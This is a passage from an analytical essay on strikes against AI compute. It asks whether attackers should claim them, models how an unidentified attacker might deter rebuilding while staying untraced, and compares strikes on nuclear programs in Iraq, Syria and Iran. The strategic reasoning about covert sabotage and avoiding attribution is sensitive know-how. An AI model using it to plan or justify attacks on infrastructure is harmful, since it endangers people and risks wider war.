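These considerations don't determine how much a year's delay is worth. An attacker that expects AI to kill everyone may value that delay so highly that almost any risk of retaliation seems acceptable, including a risk to people in other countries who never agreed to bear that risk.

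### A claim that limits the conflict

Although silence has always been safer than a claim so far, a claim could be safer if the victim would otherwise mistake an unexplained strike for the start of an invasion and attack the most likely enemy first. The attacker could prevent this mistake by claiming the strike and saying that it destroyed AI chips because it considers them dangerous, that it wants no territory, and that it will leave the armed forces and the power grid alone.

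In the calculation, suppose the victim has a 20 percent chance of starting a war out of such fear after a silent strike and a 5 percent chance after a claim with limited aims. Adding these to the earlier figures gives totals of 30 percent for silence and 45 percent for a claim, and the limit on H doubles to about 22V. If the chance of a war out of fear after a silent strike were 35 percent instead of 20, silence would be no safer than claiming.

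The victim would have to believe the explanation, though, and an attacker planning an invasion would say the same thing. The explanation would be more convincing if no troops were moving and the attacker had warned for years that it would act only against AI compute. Bloch and McManus did not test explanations like this, since the claims in their stories included no reason for the attack.

Pauly's assurance dilemma also applies. The attacker can best reassure the victim by saying that the attack is over, but a ban on rebuilding requires a threat of more attacks. Even if the attacker promised to do nothing more unless construction resumed, the victim's leaders would still have to accept the ban in public.

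### Who is making the claim

Nuclear-armed states have the least reason to fear being attacked in return if they claim a strike, but they also have the most to lose if they misjudge that risk. If a claim raised the chance of retaliation by only two percentage points, claiming would be worthwhile as long as H was below about 160V. The harm from a nuclear war could easily exceed that. An attack on the claimant's own data centers might be a more likely form of retaliation, since many of the West Point cadets preferred to respond in kind.

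A coalition would struggle to keep its role in a strike secret. If each of ten members independently had a 10 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 65 percent. A coalition that had announced its rules beforehand, as Yudkowsky and MIRI propose, would be the main suspect anyway, so it would lose little by claiming responsibility. The victim would also find it hard to punish every member. It might retaliate against only the weakest, and the others would have to decide whether to defend that member.

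Claiming responsibility is a much less favorable choice for a weaker state. Investigators may suspect a stronger country first, so silence protects the weaker state well, while a claim invites retaliation from a victim that has little to fear from it. With a 5 percent chance of retaliation after silence and 80 percent after a claim, claiming is worthwhile only if H is below about 4V, even if the threat lasts four years. Other governments would probably doubt that a weak state could keep striking, and if its threat lasted only a year and a half, H would have to be less than V.

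A company or a small group has no deterrent. A claim from its members would be a confession, and the threat would end when police arrested them. They could not bargain with a government as another state could, or promise that nobody else would attack. The country where they live might also face retaliation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration held states responsible for armed groups operating on their territory. Most of the cadets who read about insurgents without a named sponsor wanted to retaliate against the insurgents, and only 8 percent wanted to retaliate against the state they thought most likely to be behind them. But 58 percent guessed that a state was involved. Even a truthful claim by a small group could therefore leave a government suspecting a foreign rival that had nothing to do with the attack.

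## What an unidentified attacker can enforce

An attacker would run less risk of retaliation if it could prevent rebuilding without claiming the strike. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, suggest why that is difficult. They wanted to explain why some hackers claim their attacks and others deny them. For example, China denied any part in the theft of personal data on millions of American federal employees, while the Syrian Electronic Army put its logo on the websites it broke into.

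They distinguish hiding an operation from hiding who did it. Attackers nearly always hide an operation until it happens, because a victim that knew of it would fix the weakness. Whether to hide who did it is a later, political decision, so an attacker that plans to claim a strike can still surprise the victim. That decision depends largely on whether the attacker needs the victim to comply. Spies, thieves and attackers who only want to damage infrastructure don't, so they would gain nothing by claiming credit and might lose their access to the victim's network. But a coercer wants the victim to expect further attacks, and claiming the last one shows what it can do.

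On this view, an attacker that wants only a nine-month delay should keep quiet, while one that wants to prevent rebuilding should identify itself. The evidence comes from a handful of hacking cases, and bombing may be different. An attacker that uses bombs has no secret access to protect, so it has one less reason not to claim responsibility.

Poznansky and Perkoski also expect political groups to claim attacks more often than states do, because a new group has to show what it is capable of and its scattered members are hard to punish. After investigators traced cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 to groups in Russia, for example, the Russian authorities refused to hand anyone over. But if a small group claimed to have destroyed much of the world's AI compute, the claim would still simply be a confession, because several major powers would hunt for the group and few countries would dare to shelter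 it. Governments don't look very hard for people who deface websites.

Even if coercion usually requires an identified attacker, the attacker might avoid claiming responsibility publicly. It could identify itself only to the target, make its demands anonymously, rely on fear of an unknown enemy, or set up something that keeps destroying new chips automatically.

### Telling only the target

Private acknowledgement is the least radical of these, because the target still knows who is threatening it. Poznansky and Perkoski note that the target can give in while pretending not to know who struck. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) formally models a crisis in which both leaders answer to an audience at home. A private threat is less believable than a public one because the leader who makes it can back down with less political damage at home. But the other leader can also give in with less damage,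 so the private threat can be just as compelling. Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Britain over the border with Canada.

The earlier decision model shows how this might work for compute. If a data center is worth 10 and costs 3 to build, the state gives up on rebuilding once it puts the chance of a second strike above 70 percent. If its leaders would also lose 2 by giving in publicly, that threshold rises to 90 percent. A public threat that raises their estimate to 85 percent would therefore fail, while a private threat that raises it to only 75 percent would succeed.

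Governments seem to have sent each other messages through covert action. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) mentions Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia and examines in detail the covert American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Declassified documents indicate that adversaries and local allies noticed the secret military aid and drew conclusions about how determined the sender was. According to Carson and Yarhi-Milo, they took the aid seriously because the sender was using up resources it could not recover and risking both a stronger response from its rival and political trouble for its leaders at home.

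O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the case studies persuasive but questioned all three reasons. Covert action takes fewer resources than open intervention, leaders often choose it to reduce the risk of escalation, and a leader who hides an operation may be planning to abandon it if the public finds out. A rival could therefore read secrecy as weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that a rival who knows open intervention is impractical will compare covert action with doing nothing. O'Rourke accepts this for operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, where open intervention could have started a world war. But the United States attempted 66 covert regime changes during the Cold War and only 6 open ones, and in most of the covert cases it could have invaded but did not think the stakes were high enough.

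The same distinction would apply to a secret strike on AI compute. A victim with nuclear weapons may see even a hidden attack as a sign of great determination, while a weak country might conclude that its attacker didn't care enough to act openly and would stop if exposed.

O'Rourke also objects that the main message in these cases seems to be only that the sender was willing to intervene covertly in that conflict. This is a problem for a government that wants to signal that it would go to war, but it matters much less for an attacker that threatens only another covert strike. A harder problem is that the target may not know an operation was meant as a message, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy. The attacker could remove that doubt by sending an actual message in private.

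An attacker might prefer to hint at its responsibility rather than claim it. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) argues that cyber operations become much more useful when governments neither confirm nor deny them. A government could likewise refuse to comment on a burned data center and let the victim draw its own conclusions. But hints may not convey much detail. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, a deniable secret message can reveal at most whether something lies above or below a cutoff. By analogy, a victim might learn that its attacker was determined, but not how determined, much less how many chips the victim could own without being attacked again.

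Private messages work best when the attacker has only a few governments to tell. An attacker that wanted a worldwide halt would have to contact every government able to rebuild. If twenty governments each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only 12 percent. Each government would also gain some power over the attacker, because it could threaten to publish the message, or wait to publish it until the attacker needed allies. A government that gave in would still have to explain to its own companies why they could not replace their chips.

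We can't tell from the historical record how often private threats work, because the successful ones are the most likely to stay secret. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that outsiders can't tell whether a victim doesn't know who attacked it or is only pretending not to, or whether it changed a policy freely or under coercion. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski says it may take another 30 or 40 years to learn what is happening in today's cyber conflicts.

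### An anonymous demand

An attacker could state its terms without identifying itself, even to the target. The most encouraging precedent for such an attacker is the 2014 attack on Sony. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole emails and financial records, then demanded that the company not release *The Interview*, a film about assassinating Kim Jong-un. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. Sony cancelled the wide release but soon released the film online and in a limited number of cinemas. Poznansky and Perkoski consider the coercion a partial success.

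They explain that blackmailers don't need to identify themselves, because they can prove what they have by releasing some of it. Once Sony knew that its files had been stolen, it would have learned little more about what the hackers could do by knowing their name. Similarly, governments that had just lost their AI chips would hardly need convincing that somebody could destroy such chips.

But the Sony hackers already had the files they needed to carry out their threat, and better security could not have got them back. An attacker threatening a new data center has to succeed again, against an owner that has had time to prepare. Sony also had to make only one decision, about one film and by a known date, whereas a government would have to leave its data centers unbuilt for years. Perkoski himself says that the Sony case has a different dynamic from a state trying to make an opponent give up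 a nuclear weapons program, which is much closer to a ban on rebuilding.

The attacker would also have to show that its messages were genuine. Several terrorist groups often claim the same attack, and after a strike on compute a government might receive a dozen demands, some forbidding all AI chips and others asking for money. The real attacker could include a detail only it would know, but every message would also give investigators more evidence.

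The more serious weakness is assurance, as it was with WannaCry. Distrust of the attacker matters least if the attacker bans AI chips altogether and relies on denial, because a state that complies has no AI chips left to lose. It matters much more if the attacker allows some compute to make compliance attractive.

In the decision model, the option of a civilian data center with a net value of 3 lowered the break-even chance of a second strike from 70 percent to 40. Suppose the civilian site is worth 5 and costs 2 to build. If the state sees a 40 percent chance that the attacker will destroy it anyway, its expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1, and the break-even point rises to 60 percent. If the state sees a 60 percent chance, the site's expected value is zero and the break-even point returns to 70 percent, so distrust has cancelled the whole benefit of the concession.

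The attacker could try to earn trust by always using the same pseudonym and leaving permitted sites alone for several years. But governments would also see no strikes if the attacker had disbanded, lost its capability or died. A known state can show that it still has its air force while it keeps its promise, whereas an anonymous attacker would struggle to show that it still existed without attacking something. Its threat might therefore become less credible the longer it kept its promise.

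### Fear of an unknown attacker

Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They were answering Wildeford and Delaney, who had compared MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to know whom to retaliate against, but a government that sabotages a project under MAIM already knows whose project it is.

This is correct but incomplete. People avoid building on floodplains even though no one threatens them, and a company might likewise decline to build a data center where data centers keep burning down. Fear can also slow an owner that keeps building, because the owner has to pay for protection.

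However, MAIM assumes a few powerful rivals that talk to each other and say in advance what they object to. Even if the victim couldn't tell which of them had sabotaged its project, it could probably guess why. If the attacker had never said anything, the victim would have to infer the reason from the pattern of destruction alone.

It could still learn from the pattern. In another simple model, the author's own, a state has lost its chips and is deciding whether to build a new site. It sees a 0.2 chance that it faces a persistent attacker who will destroy 90 percent of rebuilt sites. If there is no such attacker, accidents and ordinary sabotage will destroy 5 percent. The expected loss is

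0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

A state that gives up only when the risk exceeds 0.7 therefore rebuilds. Suppose it then loses the new site. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that it faces a persistent attacker is now 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82. Its expected loss on the next site becomes

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05 ≈ 0.75,

which is enough to deter it, although it still has no idea who the attacker is.

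The attacker had to strike twice to teach this lesson. If investigators have an independent 0.5 chance of tracing each strike, they have a 0.75 chance (1 − 0.5²) of tracing at least one.

| What the state has seen | Chance of a persistent attacker | Expected loss on the next site | Chance that investigators have traced the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first strike | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The first strike and the loss of one rebuilt site | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
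| The first strike and the loss of two rebuilt sites | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

If the attacker had convincingly claimed responsibility after the first strike, it might have deterred the state without a second, but it would certainly have revealed itself. In this example, staying silent gives it a one-in-four chance of remaining hidden but requires another strike, with whatever deaths and risk of war that involves. The probability of being traced could be much lower for a very skilled attacker. It could also rise with each strike, as investigators compare the evidence.

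A few failures would undermine the attacker's ability to deter rebuilding. If the first rebuilt site survives, the chance of a persistent attacker falls to about 0.03 and the expected loss to 0.07. Even if the state then loses its second site, its expected loss on a third is only 0.32. An attacker that had made a public threat could explain a failure or announce that it would try again, but a silent one can influence the state only through the results of its attacks.

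The result also depends on how often accidents and other enemies destroy new sites. If they destroyed 20 percent instead of 5, a second strike would raise the expected loss only to 0.57, and the attacker would need a third. Copycats could therefore make a persistent attacker harder to recognize. A state that valued compute at 30 would never stop rebuilding in this model, because it would stop only if the expected loss exceeded 0.9, and an attacker that destroys 90 percent of rebuilt sites can't raise it above that.

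A second strike might deter many countries at once if they learned from the target's losses. But they might instead see the strikes as a feud between two rivals that had nothing to do with them. If ten countries each had to lose a rebuilt site before giving up, the attacker would have to strike eleven times, counting the first strike. Even if investigators had only a 10 percent chance of tracing each strike, they would have a 69 percent chance of tracing at least one.

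A state may also draw a different lesson than the attacker intended. If attacks destroy large sites but small, hidden ones survive, the state has reason to build more small, hidden ones.

### Destruction that continues by itself

Some readers of *AGI Ruin* took "burn all GPUs" to mean a continuing process in which machines would destroy the existing chips and then any new ones. Nobody is known to have built such machines, but in principle they would avoid the argument about coercion, because destroying each new chip is brute force.

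Owners would presumably stop buying chips if the chips kept being destroyed. Even the state that values compute at 30 would give up once it expected to lose 95 percent of new sites, because it would be spending 3 for an expected return of 1.5. An onlooker might call this deterrence, although nobody would have made a threat. The owners could occasionally build a small, cheap site to test whether new sites were still being destroyed.

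But the halt would last only if somebody controlled the process permanently. The machines would need a rule for telling forbidden chips from permitted ones, and chip designers would look for products that the rule missed. Ordinary processors can run and train AI models, though much more slowly. A rule broad enough to cover them would threaten hospitals, banks and everything else that depends on computers. The controller would also have to keep tightening the rule as training became more efficient.

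Governments might therefore try to find and arrest the controller, or seize the system and use it to destroy only their rivals' chips. If the controller were a powerful state, they might bomb it. A process that nobody could switch off would be safe from seizure, but no government could negotiate an end to it, and nobody could correct it if the rule turned out to be wrong. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI carrying out a task of this size would not be safe by default, and compares it to a nuclear core that will melt down unless its operators maintain it properly.

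Secrecy would be very hard to keep. *AGI Ruin* remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice". If attacks continued for years, each one would give investigators new evidence. An attacker powerful enough to continue despite the world's governments might not care whether they identified it, because it could resist them. A weaker attacker could not count on anonymity to protect it instead.

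### Delay, disruption or a halt

For delay alone, secrecy is an advantage, since the attacker can strike once, say nothing and hope that investigators fail to trace it.

An unidentified attacker can also cause recurring disruption, at least for a while. With a 50 percent chance of being traced each time, it would on average be caught on its second strike. If each strike caused nine months of delay, the total would be 18 months. With a 10 percent chance, it would on average be caught on its tenth strike, after causing seven and a half years of delay. Both totals are too high, because they assume that the attacker could destroy the world's chips again each time and that owners would never learn to protect them. A more plausible campaign would destroy a few large sites and make the rest more expensive to insure and guard. That might slow AI development noticeably without stopping it.

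A stable halt is much harder to reach in secret, because governments would have to keep complying as the limit tightened. They would need to ask what the limit covered, prove that they were complying and know that others were too. An attacker could perhaps stay hidden from the public if it dealt privately with a few governments, but it could not stay hidden from the governments themselves.

Anonymous attacks could lead to a stable halt if frightened governments agreed among themselves to limit AI compute and inspect each other's data centers, since each would then get its assurances from the others. The attacker would have no say in the terms, though, and the governments might find it easier to agree on catching the attacker and guarding their data centers. Any government that had signed only out of fear could also leave once the attacker was in prison.

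## What strikes on nuclear programs did to rebuilding

No government has yet tried to stop another from rebuilding its AI compute, but several have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programs in the hope of ending them permanently. The targets did not consistently rebuild after unclaimed strikes and hold back after strikes that came with an open threat, as we would expect if a lasting halt required a publicly known attacker. Syria seems to have given up after an attack that Israel refused to acknowledge for more than ten years, while Iraq began a secret weapons program after one that Israel announced the next day.

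A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Countries enrich uranium mostly by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, and they make plutonium in reactors. Attackers have therefore concentrated on enrichment plants and reactors.

| Case | Public claim | Demand | What the target did next | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | The next day | No enemy of Israel may build such weapons | Began a secret weapons program | None at the time |
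| Syria, 2007 | In 2018 | None in public, reportedly one in private | No confirmed rebuilding | None |
| Iran, 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | Never | None | Replaced its centrifuges within months | Probably cyberattacks |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Open threats and strikes | Disarm and admit inspectors | Did not restart its nuclear weapons program | Little |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Immediately | Stop enriching uranium | No confirmed enrichment, but much construction | Limited in 2025, very large in 2026 |

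### Iraq after Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Israel's government announced the raid the next day and said it would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States held up a delivery of fighter jets to Israel. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. It fired about forty missiles at Israel in 1991, but it was then trying to split the coalition that was driving it out of Kuwait.

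Iraq never replaced the Osirak reactor. But Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, but ten years after the attack Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the Osiraq strike held Iraq back for much longer than technical problems would have. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike gained much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. The two disagree mostly about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The Gulf War interrupted Iraq's secret program before it produced a weapon, so nobody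 can measure the delay by comparing dates.

Iraq knew that Israel had attacked it, roughly what Israel forbade, and that Israel was willing to use force. It responded by hiding its work. Israel had also given Iraq little reason to think that compliance would keep it safe, because it destroyed the Osirak reactor even though Iraq had signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors there.

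### Syria's reactor and Israel's silence

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. This time Israel did not announce the strike. According to Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on ‘Syrian nuclear reactor’ site*, the briefing before the mission ordered that nobody attribute the attack to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Israel had fought a painful war in Lebanon the year before, and its officials hoped that silence would let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, save face without retaliating. They called this a "zone of denial", according to a Times of Israel article republished by the American group CUFI.

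After the 2007 strike, Syria complained that Israel had entered its airspace but gave no details about the target and did not retaliate. Assad still did not retaliate when American officials described the reactor publicly in 2008, so Israel's official silence seems to have helped even after the secret was out. Silence also spared Israel from having to argue that the strike was legal. The legal site Lawfare notes that a state's actions help create customary international law only if the state also regards them as lawful. The Security Council, which had condemned Israel within two weeks of its 1981 strike, passed no such resolution in 2007.

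There is no confirmed evidence that Syria tried to rebuild. This counts against the claim that a lasting halt requires the attacker to take responsibility publicly, but Syria knew who had bombed it. According to the German magazine Der Spiegel, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked his Turkish counterpart to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another reactor, but that it planned no further attack and would not publicize the raid if Assad didn't. If this account is right, Syria received a demand, a threat and an assurance from an attacker it could identify, so this was a case of private acknowledgement.

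Assad also had other reasons not to rebuild. He had relied on North Korean help for the nearly finished reactor, and his air defenses had just failed. A civil war began three and a half years after the strike, which left little time to replace the reactor, and the Islamic State held the site for part of that war. Syria's cover-up weakens the evidence further. *Al Kibar*, by the American nonproliferation organization NTI, describes how it left the IAEA unable to establish what the building had been for.

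In March 2018, Israel claimed responsibility for its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear site, with the approval of its military censor (Even, 2018, *What Happened to Israel’s Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?*). PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* reports that Israel believed the raid had prevented escalation and strengthened deterrence. Israel's intelligence minister called it a warning for "Syria back then — and Iran today" (Euronews, 2018). DW mentioned a less strategic possible reason for the disclosure, that Olmert had a memoir coming out.

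By 2018 Syria was too weak to respond, so Israel could acknowledge its 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor and use it to threaten Iran at little risk. An attacker can stay silent while its victim is dangerous and claim the strike later. Waiting that long would be difficult after a strike on AI chips, because the owners might replace them in nine months.

### Stuxnet and the recovery of Iran's centrifuges

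The Stuxnet worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in late 2009 and early 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it, but neither government has officially acknowledged doing so. The worm showed the plant's operators normal readings, so for some time they may have thought their machines were faulty. This concealment helped the sabotage last longer but made it useless as a threat.

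Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. American officials told the Times that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while skeptics pointed out that enrichment had recovered steadily. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that malicious software had caused some damage, but Iran kept expanding and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Arabia's national oil company around 2012. The attacks were probably in part retaliation for the sabotage, though new sanctions had given Iran another motive.

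The 2015 nuclear deal removed around thirteen times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet had destroyed, leaving Iran with about 6,100 installed. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions, and inspectors could check that it had complied. The reduction did not last either. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began expanding again in 2019, and by June 2025 it had nearly 22,000 centrifuges.

### Inspections and threats in Iraq, 1991–98

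The most complete attempt at compellence followed the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors, and tied the end of sanctions to compliance. The United States and Britain openly threatened force when Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and used it several times. In January 1993, for example, American cruise missiles hit a factory that had served the nuclear program. Iraq retaliated only slightly, firing at aircraft that patrolled its skies. The United States also accused it of plotting to kill former President George H. W. Bush.

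Inspectors found much of Iraq's nuclear program that the bombing had missed. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began in 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. The inspectors supervised the destruction of equipment, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known weapons-usable uranium from Iraq.

American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear weapons program after 1991. This is the best historical support for the idea that open threats can produce a lasting halt, but the threats worked largely by making Iraq admit inspectors. Sanctions, poverty and the loss of equipment must have helped too, since Iraq did not restart the program even in the four years after 1998, when it had no inspectors.

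Braut-Hegghammer judged the air strikes of 1991 to 2003 "largely ineffectual" and thought that containment had crumbled. That judgment is fair if the strikes were meant to make Saddam Hussein cooperate. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish it for obstructing inspections. This ended the inspections, because the inspectors left just before the bombing and Saddam did not let them return until 2002. The United States then invaded in 2003, partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. A state that stops rebuilding can apparently still be attacked if it can't prove that it has stopped.

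### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Both claimed their attacks immediately. American officials said they were targeting the nuclear program, not trying to overthrow the government. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting, but its reply to the United States was restrained. After giving warning, it launched 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, about the number of heavy bombs the Americans had dropped. A ceasefire took effect on June 24. Iran's restraint toward the United States fits the idea that an attacker can limit retaliation by claiming the attack and stating limited aims, although Iran may simply have had few good options.

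*Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment program. The think tank found that the attacks had put every installed centrifuge at the three enrichment sites out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

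The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium that those centrifuges had already enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further to the usual weapons grade of about 90 percent. The agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported a year later. For AI, the equivalent might be a trained model stored far from the chips that produced it.

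President Trump threatened a second strike within days. When a reporter asked him on June 27 whether he would bomb Iran again if it was enriching uranium to a worrying level, he said he absolutely would. Iran therefore knew who was threatening it and roughly what would trigger another strike.

But the attackers also lost much of their ability to see whether Iran crossed it. IAEA inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Iran then passed a law that let its security council withhold inspections until certain security conditions were met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

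Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. No public evidence contradicted them over the next eight months, but the lack of such evidence doesn't show that the threat worked. Iran had lost its centrifuges and most of its capacity to make new ones, so it could hardly have resumed large-scale enrichment in that time even if it had ignored the threat.

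Iran kept building where it could. At Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex begun in 2020, workers sped up construction and finished a security perimeter by the autumn. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) thought Iran might be completing the centrifuge assembly plant it had originally announced, but could not confirm this from satellite images. At another tunnel site nearby, workers modified the entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* suggested Iran might be protecting the tunnels against attack or making them harder to inspect.

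### The war of 2026

On February 27, 2026, the IAEA told governments that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command posts, air defenses and missile sites. They also hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

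The 2026 attacks had more than one motive, so they did not clearly carry out the threat of June 2025. Trump had told Congress a few days earlier that Iran had restarted its nuclear program, but he also wanted to change Iran's government and cited its massacre of protesters. An Iranian official could not conclude that ending nuclear work would have prevented the attacks. Both the 2025 and the 2026 attacks also came during negotiations over the nuclear program, which makes it hard for Iran to see talks as a way to avoid being bombed.

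Iran's retaliation was far larger this time. It fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Persian Gulf, including at data centers, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. By November the American military had spent an estimated $48.3 billion on the war, and the war's unpopularity had helped cause Trump's party to lose control of Congress. Iran had held back in 2025, when the Americans limited their aims, but not after they killed its leader. Two episodes can't prove that the change in aims caused the larger retaliation, but they suggest that an attacker can't assume a second strike will bring the same retaliation as the first.

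The new attacks did more damage to the nuclear program. In May, the Institute for Science and International Security found that the strikes had wrecked important facilities and killed key personnel, according to Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. In a memorandum the two sides signed on June 17, Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo" of its nuclear program.

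Construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued in the weeks after the memorandum. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* found more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Workers were paving roads and reinforcing entrances, and had probably started building inside. Iran could argue that the status quo included a site already under construction, while the United States could call the same work a violation. Governments that agreed to freeze AI compute would have the same dispute over data centers already under construction.

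CSIS saw no sign that the site was ready for enrichment and could not confirm or refute Israeli intelligence that Iran had moved centrifuges there. It called bombing Iran every few months "insufficient and unsustainable" and thought only a verifiable agreement could permanently restrain the nuclear program.

### Iran at the end of 2026

The ceasefire collapsed in July. On July 21 Trump said the United States would hit Pickaxe Mountain "pretty soon", but CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reported in September that he had apparently not done so. On November 26 he said the site would definitely be a target if he attacked Iran again, and added that he had seen no real activity there recently.

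The original headline of i24NEWS's *Trump warns the US would hit Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) made the threat to hit the site depend on Iran rebuilding its nuclear program. In the words the article quotes, however, the threat depends only on Trump deciding to resume strikes. A threat can't deter construction if it remains after construction stops.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* describes a clearer condition, with the new year as an approximate deadline. Reuters' *Trump says US will 'see what happens' in conflict with Iran* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Trump had said only that he would "see what happens" after January 1, and did not explain why the date mattered. He had been alternating between threats to escalate and hints that he might wind the conflict down.

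American intelligence agencies assess that further strikes would neither change Tehran's negotiating position nor bring down its government, according to *Trump says renewed war 'highly unlikely,' but threatens Iranian infrastructure* (Ben Ari and Eichner, 2026). Iran has meanwhile begun building another underground site, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). Construction became visible in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. One analyst thinks the site may be a missile base, while the Institute for Science and International Security does not rule out a nuclear purpose. If the United States had to bomb every tunnel that might be nuclear, it would soon be threatening much more than enrichment.

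Inspectors still can't settle these questions. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its latest report, dated November 13 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had hoped to visit the plant in June 2025. In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council (Hilotin, *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*). On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

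Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and insisted that the agency's findings stay confidential.

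This may be an excuse, since Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information about Pickaxe Mountain, according to CSIS. But the fear is reasonable, because the attackers could use an inspector's report to choose targets, and they have already attacked twice. This is another example of Pauly's assurance dilemma, because the public threat that should discourage Iran from rebuilding also gives it a reason to keep out the inspectors who could show that it isn't rebuilding.

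Eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran has not visibly restored its enrichment program, but it hasn't agreed to end the program either, and it has put more of its work underground. The United States has shown that it will strike more than once, but also that it doesn't always strike when it says it will. After two rounds of bombing, neither side knows what would satisfy the other.

### Which governments attack

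*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear infrastructure. It uses statistical models to test what made a government more likely to do either.

The results supported the hypothesis that governments act when they feel highly threatened by another country's nuclear program. A history of violent conflict between two states had an estimated coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is very uncertain, as one would expect with such rare events. Other researchers reproduced this estimate from the original data in 2020, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

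Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states will risk serious retaliation or international condemnation to attack another country's nuclear program if they think its nuclear weapons would seriously threaten them. Many scholars had argued that fear of these consequences holds attackers back. The finding makes it more plausible that a government terrified of advanced AI would strike a second time. The study covers only the attacker's decision, so it doesn't show whether the target rebuilds.

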